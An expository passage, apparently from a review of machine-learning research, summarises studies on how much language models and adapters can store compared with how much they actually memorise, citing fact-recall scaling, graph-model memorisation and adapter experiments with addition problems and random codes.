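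### Room to memorise and actual memorisation

In released models, W predicts how many obscure facts a model can recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights on questions such as when little-known institutions were founded. The logarithm of W accounted for 91% of the variation in their scores. Newer models did not score significantly higher than older ones of the same size, although models of a given size have improved quickly at reasoning. Larger models often train on more text as well, so the correlation may not be due to W alone. An estimate of a single model's W from its score can be off by a factor of three in either direction.

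A model may also store much less than it has room for. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) describes models trained to generate networks of nodes and links. One model had 3.4 times as many weights as another but reproduced 20% of its training data, compared with 32% for the smaller model, because it had trained for less time relative to its size. When training lasted equally long, larger models memorised more.

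Structure in the data reduces how much a network has to store. Basareh and colleagues made some relations symmetric, so that if A was linked to B, B was also linked to A. Smaller transformers could then recall the same number of facts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned only the step size and batch size, so whether a network uses structure can depend on how it is trained.

Tan and colleagues compared how much an adapter could store with how much it memorised. The adapter had 2.2 million weights, enough to store roughly 4 million bits at 2 bits per weight. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 additions of three-digit numbers, which raised accuracy on new additions from 77% to about 95%. To estimate how much it had memorised, they measured how much better it compressed the training answers than new ones, then subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other additions.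 The result was about 193 bits for all 2,000 examples, less than 0.01% of the adapter's capacity.

In a second task, the adapter learned to read details from personnel records. The training data also contained random codes that appeared nowhere in the questions, so no rule could predict them. The adapter stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. Eight-digit codes carry 26.4 bits each, and the adapter stored an average of 4.5 bits when a code appeared once in the training data and 23.8 bits when it appeared 16 times. When Tan and colleagues instead trained the adapter by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers without showing them, it stored none of the codes because it almost never produced a correct one by chance.
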